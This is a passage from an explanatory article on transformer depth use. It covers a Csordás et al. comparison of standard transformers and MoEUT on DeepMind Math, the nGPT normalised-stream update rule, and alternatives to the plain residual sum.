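Csordás and colleagues asked whether the architecture or the training objective makes pretrained models use the same depth for easy and hard problems. They trained standard transformers and MoEUT models, each with 244 million parameters, from scratch on DeepMind Math, a set of computer-generated maths problems. MoEUT reuses its layers and sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks.

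They trained each model in two ways. In one, it had to predict every token, including the numbers in the question, which are essentially random. In the other, only the answer counted. Accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training was:

| Model | Learns to predict the question | Learns only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

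Leaving the question out of the training objective helped both models, but MoEUT gained 27 points and the standard transformer only 7. Sharing layers was an advantage only when the models weren't trained to predict the question. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the question uses much of its capacity to match the probabilities of unpredictable tokens.

They then repeated the erasure test they had used on Llama. In all the models trained from scratch, numbers needed for later steps stayed important until later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, and stronger still when MoEUT wasn't trained to predict the question. The fine-tuned Llama had shown no such shift on most examples.

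The standard transformer showed the shift even when it learned to predict the question. So neither the ordinary architecture nor the ordinary objective is enough to prevent a model from using more depth for later steps. The remaining possible causes are the size of the models and the difference between training on general text and on a narrow set of maths problems. But the erasure test covered only four examples, and finding the cause would require training the same architecture on mixtures of general text and maths.

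### Putting the stream itself on a sphere

In an ordinary transformer, only the normalised copies lie on a sphere. nGPT, a design that Ilya Loshchilov and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the stream there as well. After each attention or feed-forward block $F$, it updates the token vector by

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \alpha \odot (\mathrm{Norm}(F(h)) - h)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ scales a vector to length 1 and $\alpha$ contains a learned step size for each coordinate. The vectors that make up the weight matrices also have length 1.

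Here the block outputs a point on the sphere, and the token vector moves part of the way towards it. If all step sizes equal $\alpha$ and the output is at right angles to the current vector, the vector turns by $\arctan(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, which is 3 degrees for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 45 degrees for $\alpha = 0.5$. The rule also multiplies the old vector by $1-\alpha$ before rescaling the result, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum of updates.

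nGPT builds the popular picture into its architecture, but this doesn't guarantee refinement. The learned step sizes can be large, and the point a block moves toward can be far from the final prediction. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer to reach the same accuracy, depending on the length of the texts. Fewer training steps save less time if each one takes longer. The design also changes how the weights develop during training, which could explain the speed-up even if the path of the token vectors mattered little.

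The parallel streams of DeepSeek-V4 and the Attention Residuals of Kimi K3 depart from the plain sum in other ways. If they improve a model for the same compute, one equally weighted total is probably a poor way to store many layers' results. New updates may get lost as the stream grows, which would also be a problem for a refining network. Or some blocks may need a particular earlier result undiluted, which fits the tracing of Texas before Austin better than it fits a series of small corrections. The weights that Attention Residuals learns could help distinguish these explanations. If most blocks weighted all earlier outputs about equally, they would be using little more than the plain sum, whereas sharp peaks at a few distant layers would indicate that they depend on specific results.
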